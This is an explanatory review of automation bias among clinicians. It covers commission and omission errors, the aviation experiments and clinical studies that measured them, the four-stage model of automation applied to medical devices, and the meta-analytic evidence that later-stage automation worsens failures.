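# Automation bias among clinicians, from tools that gather information to tools that act

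## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias occurs when people rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves, and make errors as a result. In medicine the machine is usually clinical decision support, which *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) defines as software that helps physicians and other health professionals with decision-making tasks. Examples include prescribing software that warns of drug interactions, programs that print a reading on an electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity), software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and chatbots that propose diagnoses. These tools automate different stages of clinical work, from gathering information to carrying out treatment, and all of them are sometimes wrong.

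Researchers sort the resulting errors into two kinds. A commission error is following wrong output from a tool. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes one from a hospital ward. A patient was due 300 mg of Dilantin, an anti-seizure drug. The screen of the ward's automated dispensing cabinet showed long-acting diltiazem 300 mg, a heart drug that lowers blood pressure. The nurse taking out the medication noticed that the screen and the patient's medication record disagreed, and followed the screen. Staff discovered the mistake the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

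An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the tool did not point it out. Suppose a hospital's prescribing software normally warns when a new drug interacts with one the patient already takes. A doctor orders the antibiotic clarithromycin for a patient on simvastatin. The combination is dangerous, but the interaction is missing from the software's database, so no warning appears. The doctor takes this as evidence that the order is safe and signs without reading the drug list. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants made both kinds of error when the software's alerts were wrong, and far fewer errors when the alerts were right.

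Definitions differ in how much the clinician must have known. Goddard's glossary counts any case in which the user wrongly follows incorrect advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 paper, reserves "commission error" for cases in which clinicians follow wrong advice despite having clinical information that contradicts it. This narrower definition fits the nurse at the dispensing cabinet. It is also closer to the ordinary sense of a bias, since a clinician who had no way to detect the fault did not neglect anything. Experimenters tend to use the wider definition because wrong answers are much easier to count than neglected checks.

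### Complacency, trust and reasonable reliance

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. A nurse who checks an infusion pump once a shift, when its history of faults warrants hourly checks, is complacent even if the pump runs perfectly all night. Automation bias, by contrast, requires an error. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's mistakes when the system has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift.

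Those conditions describe monitoring work, and for a long time human factors researchers attributed over-reliance mainly to divided attention. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the experiments and found automation bias in single tasks too. These were typically diagnostic tasks in which verification (checking the tool's output against evidence that does not come from the tool) was complex. A doctor with only one ECG to read can still be misled by the computer's reading. Alberdi (2009) had already objected to "complacency" as a catch-all explanation, arguing that many such errors come from how people make decisions under uncertainty, and depend on the details of the case, the user's skills and the design of the tool. Telling doctors to be more vigilant may therefore do little when they did look at the trace but the printed reading changed what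 they saw in it.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe trust as an attitude that influences reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust is one influence among others, and its effect is strongest when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully. A resident who distrusts an ECG program may still sign off its reading at four in the morning, while a colleague who trusts the program may reread every trace. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot establish automation bias.

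The opposite failure is under-reliance, which means ignoring or discounting output that would have improved the decision. Lee and See call this "disuse" and call inappropriate reliance "misuse". Goddard noted that clinicians routinely disable or ignore alarms on monitoring devices, and that in medicine disuse had received far more deliberate study than over-reliance.

A good deal of dependence on machines falls between the two failures and is sensible. Suppose a clinician reads 80% of ECGs correctly and a program reads 95% correctly. If nothing in the trace or the chart allows the clinician to tell the program's wrong readings from its right ones, the best available policy is to accept them all, even though one in twenty will be wrong. Those errors count against the tool, but they are poor evidence of bias in the clinician. A clinician shows bias when evidence that would have exposed the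 wrong reading was within reach and worth the time, and the clinician did not look at it or gave it too little weight. How much time a check is worth is a matter of judgement, which is one reason researchers disagree about how common automation bias is.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the concept in the 1990s, in aviation research with NASA. For *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors because of the automation. They attributed these errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ..." (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). The two kinds of error need not occur together. Goddard cites a 1997 aviation study by Mosier's group that found an omission rate of 55% and no commission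 errors.

The experiment that isolated the effect most cleanly appears in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA. Skitka asked 80 undergraduates to perform a simplified flying task. They held a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka had warned the students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

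Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six implies 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on their screens, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they did better over the whole session, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the students without the aid.

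On average, the students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so they did not make these errors because they overrated it. Errors of both kinds were more common among students who believed that the aid made them more accurate or let them offload responsibility for the task. Students pressing buttons for course credit are in a very different position from physicians treating patients, and few clinical questions come with an infallible gauge to check. But the design allowed a comparison on identical events, which many later clinical studies lacked.

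Clinical researchers began measuring automation bias before they had a name for it. In 1995, Hillson and colleagues gave clinicians ten written cases with ECGs. Half of the clinicians also received computer-generated reports, and those who received an erroneous report were more likely to make the same error. Similar results were scattered across research on ECG programs, mammography and diagnostic software until Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt collected them in a systematic review, published in 2012. Goddard's thesis of the same year contains a version of the review. Goddard selected 74 studies from 13,821 papers, including 30 from healthcare and 26 from aviation. Most of the 74 found that decision support improved its users' performance overall.

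Goddard pooled four healthcare studies that had a comparison group without the tool to estimate the effect of wrong advice. Participants with the tool followed the erroneous advice in 231 of 427 opportunities (54%), while participants without it made the corresponding error in 172 of 407 (42%). The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter. Three of the studies concerned ECGs. The fourth fits less well because it compared how well nurses caught drug infusion errors when working from computer-generated and from handwritten orders.

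Four other studies recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a system. Clinicians switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6% to 11% of all cases. Friedman and colleagues (1999) tested two diagnostic programs and found the lowest rate, 6%, while clinicians gained a correct diagnosis in 12% of cases. Westbrook and colleagues (2005) found that correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, while 7% of cases went from right to wrong. McKibbon and colleagues (2006) found the highest rate, 11%, but the physicians in that study looked up answers in electronic sources they chose themselves, which is quite different from receiving a machine's advice.

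Goddard finished searching the literature in January 2010, and the tools studied were rule-based ECG readers, early detection software and text-based reference systems. The review established that automation bias occurs among clinicians and that it can coexist with a net benefit, but its percentages can't be used to estimate how often present-day tools mislead their users.

### Three comparisons

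Clinicians cannot simply report their own automation bias. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a 2026 paper, describes a crossover study in which Ong and colleagues had clinicians work through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. The clinicians became more confident with the AI even when their answers changed from correct to incorrect. Researchers therefore have to infer the bias from clinicians' answers, and have used three comparisons to do it.

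Suppose clinicians answer 80% of a set of cases correctly without a tool, 90% when a tool gives them correct advice, and 60% when it gives them wrong advice.

Comparing wrong advice with no advice measures the harm directly, as 80 minus 60, or 20 percentage points. If the researchers assign clinicians at random and use the same cases in both groups, the difference shows that the wrong advice caused additional errors. The unaided baseline is essential. In Goddard's four pooled studies, counting every matching error in the aided group as automation bias would have given a figure of 54%, but the tool accounted for about 12 points of that, and the rest would probably have happened anyway. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. The comparison cannot show whether the clinicians skipped a check or made one and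 then misjudged the evidence. It also cannot show that the advice misled them because it came from a machine, since wrong advice from a colleague might mislead just as much. And because the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong, the result does not indicate how many patients the tool would harm in use.

Many studies instead compare clinicians' accuracy with wrong advice to their accuracy with right advice, because this requires no unaided group. In the example the gap is 90 minus 60, or 30 points. The gap shows that the clinicians' answers move with the advice, but it does not measure harm, because 10 of the 30 points are the benefit of good advice. A group that scored 80% unaided, 90% with right advice and 80% with wrong advice would show a gap of 10 points and no harm.

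A well-known mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the 2026 narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?*, used this design. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested BI-RADS categories (the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks) that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced readers were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the comparison contains no unaided readings, the 60-point drop among inexperienced readers does not measure the size of the harm. Some harm is still hard to deny, because if the wrong suggestions had made no difference, these readers would have rated only a fifth of the same images correctly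 on their own.

The remaining method is to record a clinician's answer, show the advice and record the answer again. Goddard called a switch from right to wrong the "clearest measure" of automation bias, because it identifies a clinician who had the correct answer and dropped it. Comparing only overall accuracy can undercount these switches. In the example, correct answers fall from 80 to 60 across 100 cases with wrong advice. Clinicians could have abandoned 20 correct answers, or abandoned 25 and corrected five wrong ones after the advice prompted them to think again.

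Before-and-after studies have two weaknesses. First, people change some answers on a second look even without advice, and the studies in Goddard's review did not control for this. Second, the procedure requires all clinicians to search for and weigh the evidence before they see the tool, including those who would rely on the tool instead in an ordinary clinic. The method therefore probably underestimates automation bias, especially omission errors.

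The measured rate of automation bias also depends on the denominator. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 scenarios and then saw advice that was wrong 30% of the time. They switched from a right to a wrong prescription in 27 of the 520 cases (5.2%). But only 156 cases came with wrong advice, and the doctors' first answers were right only about half the time. If about half were also right in the cases with wrong advice, and if every switch followed wrong advice, the doctors gave up roughly a third of their correct answers when the advice was wrong.

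### When a tool that misleads still helps

How these effects add up depends on how often the tool is right. Call that proportion *p*. In the invented example, overall accuracy with the tool is

0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*).

This equals the unaided 80% when *p* is 2/3. Clinicians do better with the tool if it is right more often than that and worse if it is right less often, although the harm from each piece of wrong advice is the same in both cases. The threshold is the drop in accuracy that wrong advice causes (20 points) divided by the difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice (30 points). Calculating that drop requires an unaided baseline, so the threshold can't be worked out from a study that lacks one.

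With a tool that is right 90% of the time, 1,000 cases come out as follows:

| Advice | Cases | Correct unaided | Correct with tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 720 | 810 | +90 |
| Wrong | 100 | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 870 | +70 |

The tool raises accuracy from 80% to 87%, but it also causes automation bias. Clinicians gain 90 correct answers by using it and lose 20. A trial that reported only average accuracy would not reveal the 20 losses, and a study that tested only wrong advice would find a 20-point harm without counting the 90 gains. The formula also gives every error the same weight, although 20 missed heart attacks could matter more than 90 minor errors corrected.

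The example also assumes that clinicians working alone do equally well on the cases the tool gets right and the cases it gets wrong. That assumption fails in Skitka's data. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students with it gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it. On the 12 where it was silent or wrong, they gave about six fewer, which leaves the net gain of five. Those 12 events happened to be easy. By subtraction from Skitka's totals, unaided students got about 99% of them right, against 82% of the rest. Aided students scored 94% when the aid was right and 47% when it was silent or wrong, a gap of 47 points. Measured against unaided students on the same 12 events, the harm was about 52 points. Comparing aided students' scores on the two sets of events therefore slightly understates the harm here, although it overstates the harm in the invented example.

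## The four stages of automation and where clinical tools fit

Researchers have measured automation bias with tools that do quite different jobs. An ECG program interprets a trace, a prescribing alert points out a problem with an order, and Skitka's aid told students which button to press. Comparing such results requires some way of sorting the tools. Many researchers use the model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It divides work into four stages, which roughly follow the steps a person takes from noticing something to responding to it:

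- Information acquisition is gathering data and directing attention to it.
- Information analysis is combining the data into an assessment of the situation.
- Decision selection is choosing what to do.
- Action implementation is doing it.

A designer can automate any of these stages and leave the others to people. For example, one clinic might use software to check every retinal photograph for signs of diabetic eye disease, while its doctors choose all the treatments. Another might use a program to calculate every dose but leave diagnosis to its doctors.

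### Levels and degree of automation

Designers can also automate a stage partly or completely, and the idea of levels is older than the idea of stages. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale in 1978. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Applied to the choice of an antibiotic, their scale looks like this:

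| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the doctor chooses the drug and orders it |
| 2 | Lists all the suitable drugs |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Suggests one and orders it if the doctor approves |
| 6 | Orders it unless the doctor objects within a set time |
| 7 | Orders it, then tells the doctor |
| 8 | Orders it and tells the doctor only if asked |
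| 9 | Orders it and tells the doctor only if its own rules call for that |
| 10 | Chooses and orders without involving the doctor at all |

Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the choice. From level 5 upwards, the computer also places the order, and the levels differ in how much say the doctor has and how much the doctor finds out. The scale therefore combines decision selection and action implementation, and it leaves out the stages before them. Parasuraman and colleagues gave each stage its own level.

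A high level of automation is harder to picture at an early stage. *Algorithms in the court*, a study of automated judicial decisions, defines levels of information acquisition that apply well to hospitals. At a low level, the computer gathers and displays records and offers filters. At an intermediate level it also highlights what is relevant, and at a high level it puts the records in order of priority. At the full level it filters and prioritises the information without displaying any of it. A hospital equivalent would be a program that picks out laboratory results and feeds them into a risk score, so that no clinician sees which results it left out.

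The degree of automation combines stage and level in one ranking. A higher level at the same stage counts as a higher degree, so a program that orders an antibiotic unless the doctor objects ranks above one that only suggests it. A later stage at the same level does too, so a program that suggests a single treatment ranks above one that suggests a single diagnosis.

The ranking fails when one tool automates a later stage but the other automates its stage at a higher level. Retinal software that issues a final reading without a clinician viewing the photograph automates information analysis (stage 2) at a high level, perhaps level 9. A program that lists all the suitable antibiotics once a doctor has diagnosed an infection automates decision selection (stage 3) at level 2. If a stage and a level are each worth one point, the retinal software scores 2 + 9 = 11 and the antibiotic program 3 +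 2 = 5. If a stage is worth ten points and a level one, the scores are 20 + 9 = 29 and 30 + 2 = 32, and the order reverses. Stages and levels are only orderings, so the model gives no way to decide how many levels a stage is worth. The claim that failures do more damage as the degree of automation rises therefore cannot be used to predict which tool in such a pair would do more damage if it failed.

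Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors in complex industrial systems, call levels-of-automation frameworks "abstractions suffering a crisis of confidence" and question their value in designing highly automated systems. They criticize the use of levels to predict how people will perform. Sorting studies by what the tool did is a much less demanding use of the model, although tools in the same category can still differ greatly.

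### One patient, four stages

Suppose a 70-year-old man is on a hospital ward two days after bowel surgery. His doctors are watching for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

The bedside monitor sounds an alarm because the patient's mean blood pressure has fallen to 61, below the limit of 65. This is information acquisition, because the alarm draws attention to a measurement and the nurse and doctor still have to work out why the pressure fell. Infection, bleeding or too much anaesthetic from an epidural could explain it.

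A program in the electronic record then combines his blood pressure, heart rate, temperature, white cell count and lactate (which builds up when tissues are short of oxygen) and reports a 72% probability of sepsis. This is information analysis, because the program has done part of the interpreting. A doctor who accepts the figure may not consider bleeding.

In the next stage, decision selection, the software recommends antibiotics, intravenous fluid and norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. If the doctor can order all three with one click, the software is operating at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

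Finally, an infusion pump checks his blood pressure every minute and changes the norepinephrine dose to keep the pressure at 65. This is action implementation, and nobody approves the individual changes. A pump that runs at a rate set by a nurse also implements an action, but people choose the dose. The self-adjusting pump measures the pressure, compares it with the target, selects a dose and delivers it, so it automates all four stages of one narrow task. Tools that automate a later stage often automate the earlier ones too, and people usually classify a tool by the latest stage it reaches.

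Now suppose the man has no infection and is bleeding into his abdomen. The alarm correctly signalled low pressure, but the score was wrong. A falling haemoglobin (the oxygen-carrying protein in blood) would have pointed to the bleeding. The treatment recommendation is wrong only because it relied on the score. The pump then works as designed and holds the pressure at 65, which removes the low reading that might have made someone check him again. The remaining sign for the nurse to notice is a dose that keeps rising.

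A fault can therefore begin at one stage and reach the clinician at another. A doctor who sees only the recommended treatment has to work back to the score behind it to find out what went wrong. An experiment that shows doctors that recommendation tests how they respond to automated decision selection, even though the error began in information analysis.

### Is a diagnosis a decision?

Many doctors would object to this account of the sepsis score. They would say that concluding a patient has sepsis is itself a decision, and often a harder one than choosing the treatment.

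Human factors researchers, including Wickens, have usually placed diagnosis before the decision. In their standard health care example, calling attention to abnormal symptoms is information acquisition, forming a diagnosis is information analysis, recommending a treatment is decision selection, and an automated infusion pump carries out the action. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a survey of intensive care products, uses a similar taxonomy that groups diagnosis with monitoring under "assessment" and puts treatment guidance under "intervention".

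Medical and legal writers, however, often group diagnosis with decision-making. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* lists diagnostic decisions alongside prognostic and therapeutic ones. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal analysis of European data protection rules, treats software that classifies a skin lesion as benign or malignant as making a medical decision. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places diagnostic and treatment-planning systems at the same level if a clinician must approve their output.

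Much of this disagreement comes from defining the task differently. A radiologist's task is to report a scan, so it ends with a diagnosis such as "pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung). The doctor on the ward then has to use that diagnosis to choose a treatment. If the patient had a bleeding ulcer last week, the doctor has to decide whether a blood thinner would do more harm than the clot.

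The boundary between analysis and decision depends on how the task is defined. For example, an ECG program might print the duration of the QRS complex (the time the electrical signal takes to spread through the heart's main pumping chambers), the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes), and advice to start a blood thinner.

| Output | If the task is reading the ECG | If the task is treating the patient |
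|---|---|---|
| QRS duration of 140 milliseconds | Information analysis | Information analysis |
| Atrial fibrillation | Decision selection | Information analysis |
| Start a blood thinner | Outside the task | Decision selection |

For a study of automation bias, it makes sense to define the task as treating the patient and to class diagnosis as information analysis. A patient can get the right treatment despite a wrong diagnosis, or a bad treatment after a correct one, so it helps to record the two errors separately. A diagnosis is also a claim about the patient's condition that further tests can often confirm or refute, while the best treatment also depends on the patient's other illnesses and preferences. Human factors researchers have applied the model to health care in this way, so their claims about the boundary can be tested on clinical tools without redefining it.

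The convention of classing diagnosis as "information analysis" makes it sound preliminary, but for a radiologist or a pathologist the diagnosis is the final judgement. The level of automation therefore has to show whether software assists with that judgement or makes it. Software that offers a radiologist a possible reading and software that issues the report alone both automate information analysis, but the second does so at a far higher level.

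### What authorised devices do

Where the boundary is drawn affects how the devices on the market are classified. *AI technologies and their application in health care settings* (Magrabi, 2022) presents an analysis of 49 medical devices that use machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from data. Magrabi and colleagues had collected devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to February 2020. They classified four as automating information acquisition, 14 information analysis, 29 decision selection and two action implementation.

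The researchers defined decision selection as providing an outcome for the clinical task, whatever that task was, so a diagnosis counted as a decision if the device was for diagnosis. Under this definition, 31 of the 49 devices seem to fall beyond the boundary between analysis and decision. The 29 devices included ten that sent triage notifications, 12 that reported a disease or marked its features on an image, and five that assigned a clinical grade, such as breast density. Only one device in the whole sample recommended treatment, using data from glucose monitors and insulin pumps.

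If the task is treating the patient, those 27 notifications, findings and grades all belong before the boundary, and at most two of the 29 devices remain in decision selection. The two devices in action implementation did not treat anyone either. One automatically captured ultrasound images of the heart when their quality was good enough, and the other adjusted the X-ray beam during live imaging. Defining the task this way reduces the number of devices beyond the boundary from 31 to at most four, including these two, even though the devices themselves do nothing different.

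Two members of the team separately classified each device using written criteria. They agreed moderately well on the stage, with an intraclass correlation of 0.70 (1 would be perfect agreement), and almost perfectly on how independently the device was meant to work, at 0.97, so stage was harder to judge.

For independence, the team used three categories, which Magrabi distinguishes by asking whether the user can verify the output and whether the user can act on it:

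- Assistive devices (23 of the 49) overlap with the clinician's own work, and the clinician has to confirm the result. One example identifies abnormal heart rhythms, and its instructions say that clinicians "must not use the [AI] generated output as the primary interpretation".
- Autonomous information devices (12) supply something that clinicians use without producing it themselves, such as a measurement of lung volume.
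- Autonomous decision devices (14) provide a decision that others can act on. Most of them send triage notifications. Another, IDx-DR, screens retinal photographs in primary care, and its result is the basis for referring a patient to a specialist.

These categories resemble levels of automation, but they are based on the manufacturers' stated intentions. A label that makes the clinician responsible for the final reading does not ensure that the clinician examines the trace. Automation bias arguably matters most with assistive devices, because their safety depends on a check that a busy doctor may skip.

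A more recent count suggests the mix has changed little. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) covers 104 devices authorised between May 2021 and April 2023. It classes 52% as assistive (47% in the earlier sample), 27% as autonomous information (24%) and 21% as autonomous decision (29%). Of the 104 devices, 99 used imaging data.

The list has grown a great deal since then. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, or 1,195 distinct devices after merging versions of the same product. Radiology accounted for 76% of the authorisations.

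*Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) sorted the 1,357 entries on the FDA list in January 2026 by their main function. Of these, 57.5% interpreted images and signals, 28.0% produced risk scores, alerts and predictions, and only 7.7% helped to plan, guide or deliver treatment. These categories do not match the four stages, since planning software and surgical robots share a category, but they suggest that most authorised devices still inform an assessment and leave the treatment to clinicians.

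None of these counts covers every tool clinicians use. The FDA regulates only a subset of health care AI as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The counts also cover what companies may sell, so a product used in one hospital counts as much as one used in a thousand.

### Marks, alerts and queues

Some tools are hard to place even after diagnosis has been assigned to a stage. It helps to classify them by what they give the clinician rather than what they compute. Software that marks a suspicious area on a mammogram may calculate a probability of cancer for every region of the image. If the radiologist sees only a mark, the software is performing information acquisition, because it directs attention to a place and leaves the interpretation open. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* makes a similar distinction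 between abnormality detection, which calls attention to areas of an image, and disease classification, which produces a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

Small changes to the display would move the same software to a later stage. If it printed "87% likely to be malignant" beside the mark, it would be automating information analysis, and if it printed "biopsy recommended", it would be automating decision selection. The stage also depends on how the radiologist uses the software. A radiologist who treats an unmarked mammogram as normal is using the software to interpret the image, although it was only supposed to help with the search.

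A drug interaction alert is harder to classify. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a 2026 review, applies the four-stage model to tools that check patients' medication lists. It treats compiling the list as information acquisition, finding discrepancies as information analysis and resolving them as decision selection. By analogy, an alert that compares a new order with the patient's other drugs would be information analysis.

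A basic drug interaction alert only looks up a pair of drugs in a table and shows the prescriber that they interact. A doctor who orders clarithromycin for a patient on simvastatin still has to judge how serious the interaction is for this patient, at this dose and length of treatment. A basic alert therefore fits better under information acquisition. An alert that estimates the patient's own risk belongs in information analysis, and one that proposes a different antibiotic belongs in decision selection.

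*Automation in surgery* (Manzey, Strauss and colleagues, 2009) combines the first two stages, acquisition and analysis, in its classification of surgical assistance systems, and keeps decision-making and the execution of surgery separate from them. Whether a basic alert counts as acquisition or analysis, it still comes before the boundary between analysis and decision.

Triage software looks for signs of a stroke or another emergency and moves the suspect scan up the radiologist's reading list. Magrabi and colleagues classed this as an autonomous decision. In terms of running the department it is one, because the software determines which scan the radiologist reads next. Rowe and colleagues instead grouped triage notifications with risk scores.

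If the task is treating the patient, however, the software has only changed the order in which a doctor sees the evidence. It automates information acquisition at a high level, as long as a radiologist still reads every scan. A scan with a missed bleed may wait longer, but a radiologist will still read it eventually. If the department stops reading the scans that the software passes as normal, the software has taken over reading them and is automating information analysis at or near the highest level.

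Classified by what they give the clinician, common tools fall into these groups:

| Stage | Tools | What is left to the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Monitor alarms, marks on images, basic drug interaction alerts, reordered reading lists, summaries of the patient's record | Working out what the evidence means |
| Information analysis | Risk scores, ECG readings, findings on scans, lists of possible diagnoses | Choosing what to do |
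| Decision selection | Recommended treatments, doses, biopsies or referrals | Approving the choice and carrying it out |
| Action implementation | Self-adjusting pumps, implanted defibrillators, software that places orders without approval | Supervising and stepping in |

A single chatbot reply can fall into three of these rows. For example, a doctor describes a patient with a cough and a fever, and the chatbot summarises the history, lists pneumonia as the most likely diagnosis and recommends amoxicillin. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes that hospitals divide such work into units, including summarisation, differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) and treatment recommendation, and set the amount of checking for each. The same division works for classifying studies. Researchers who score only the doctors' diagnoses are measuring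 the effect of automated information analysis, while those who score the treatment plans are measuring the effect of automated decision selection.

The division is less clear to the doctor, who reads the whole reply at once. A confidently worded plan for treating pneumonia may make the diagnosis seem more certain. To measure that effect, an experimenter would have to give some doctors the diagnosis alone and others the same diagnosis with the plan.

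## Does later-stage automation make failures worse?

Many human factors researchers attach a prediction to the four-stage model. They expect a tool with a higher degree of automation to help people more when it works and to leave them worse off when it fails. Christopher Wickens, who helped devise the model, calls this the lumberjack effect. Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the higher it stands. The argument has five steps:

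1. More automation improves routine work.
2. It also leaves people with less of the reasoning to do.
3. People who do less of the reasoning know less about the situation.
4. People who know less cope worse when the automation fails.
5. The loss is steepest at the boundary between analysis and decision.

Suppose two hospitals treat the man from the previous section, who is bleeding into his abdomen although the software puts his probability of sepsis at 72%. In one hospital, the software gives only the score. The doctor still has to choose between antibiotics, fluid and a blood transfusion, and may check the patient's haemoglobin to decide. In the other, the software also recommends a treatment for sepsis, which the doctor can order with one click without weighing infection against bleeding. If the software then crashes, the doctor who had to choose should have better situation awareness,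 which means knowing the current state of the patient and the equipment and what is likely to happen next. One possible reason is the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they have produced it than when they have only read it.

Clinicians who do less of the reasoning could plausibly know less about their patients, but this is not always the case. A nurse who no longer has to adjust a patient's norepinephrine every few minutes could use the time to examine his abdomen, and would then know more about him. On a busy ward, the nurse might spend that time on another patient instead.

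It is also unclear what counts as a failure in this argument. Staff usually notice when a tool stops working, and then have to do its job by hand. But if the tool gives a plausible wrong answer, someone has to recognise the error before anyone can respond. Automation bias concerns wrong answers, while much of the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from breakdowns.

### The 2014 meta-analysis

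The main evidence is a meta-analysis that Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues published in 2014. They collected 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The tasks included controlling industrial processes, flying aircraft and directing air traffic.

Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by degree of automation and then by how well people did, treating any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which compares the two rankings pair by pair and runs from +1 (more automation always goes with a better result) to −1 (always with a worse one). They then averaged the taus across experiments.

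| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

These figures fit the lumberjack effect. In a separate analysis of six experiments that had compared automation on both sides of the boundary between analysis and decision, Onnasch and colleagues reported a tau of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once a machine takes over some or all of the choice of action.

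A tau of −.34 describes how consistently performance fell as automation increased, so it doesn't mean that performance fell by a third. A small but statistically significant loss counts as much as a large one, and a real effect that a small experiment failed to detect counts as zero. The researchers acknowledged that this coding could hide real trends.

The evidence that more automation worsens performance during breakdowns and reduces situation awareness is also weaker than the evidence that it improves routine performance. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and obtained p-values of .031 for breakdowns and .049 for situation awareness. Two-tailed tests would have doubled both values, putting them above the usual cut-off of .05. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments that measured it,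 rose in two and did not change in four.

Onnasch and colleagues also defined situation awareness very broadly, counting omission and commission errors as signs of poor awareness alongside direct tests of what people knew. This makes the figure of −.29 more relevant to automation bias, but it weakens the explanation that relies on poor awareness. If a researcher infers poor awareness from someone following wrong advice, poor awareness cannot then explain why they followed it.

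Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. The other four used military personnel, air traffic controllers or airline pilots, and none of the 18 studied clinicians. Jamieson and Skraaning extracted the results of those four and found little sign of the predicted pattern. Only one of them, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and its tau was zero.

### Two experiments behind the figure of −.90

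The striking result at the boundary rests on less evidence than the number of experiments suggests. All six measured routine performance, but the published table of results gives a value for performance after a breakdown for only two of them. One is a 2011 experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, with a tau of −1. The other is by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, with a tau of −.816. The average of the two is −.908, which matches the reported −.90 apart from rounding. The same three researchers in Berlin ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. (The routine figure has a separate problem: the six values in the table average +.74, not +.68.)

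Even these two results don't clearly show that the loss occurs at the boundary. The 2012 experiment compared an aid that diagnosed a fault, one that also recommended what to do, and one that also did it. Its tau of −.816 is what the formula gives when two of the three pairwise comparisons favour less automation and the third is a tie (−2/√6, after adjusting for the tie). The tau would be the same whether the loss came when the aid began to recommend actions or when it began to carry them out, so only the experiment's own results can show which it was.

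### Diagnosing, recommending and acting in one experiment

Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system normally kept the oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within range automatically. When a part such as a valve or sensor broke, an alarm came on, and the student had to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part of the system by hand for the minute the repair took. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

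The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The diagnosis group had an aid that named the fault (information analysis). The recommendation group's aid also listed the actions to take (decision selection). The action group's aid did all of this and then carried out the actions once the student approved them (action implementation). The diagnosis was the same in all three aided groups, so the experiment isolated the effect of what the aid did after the diagnosis.

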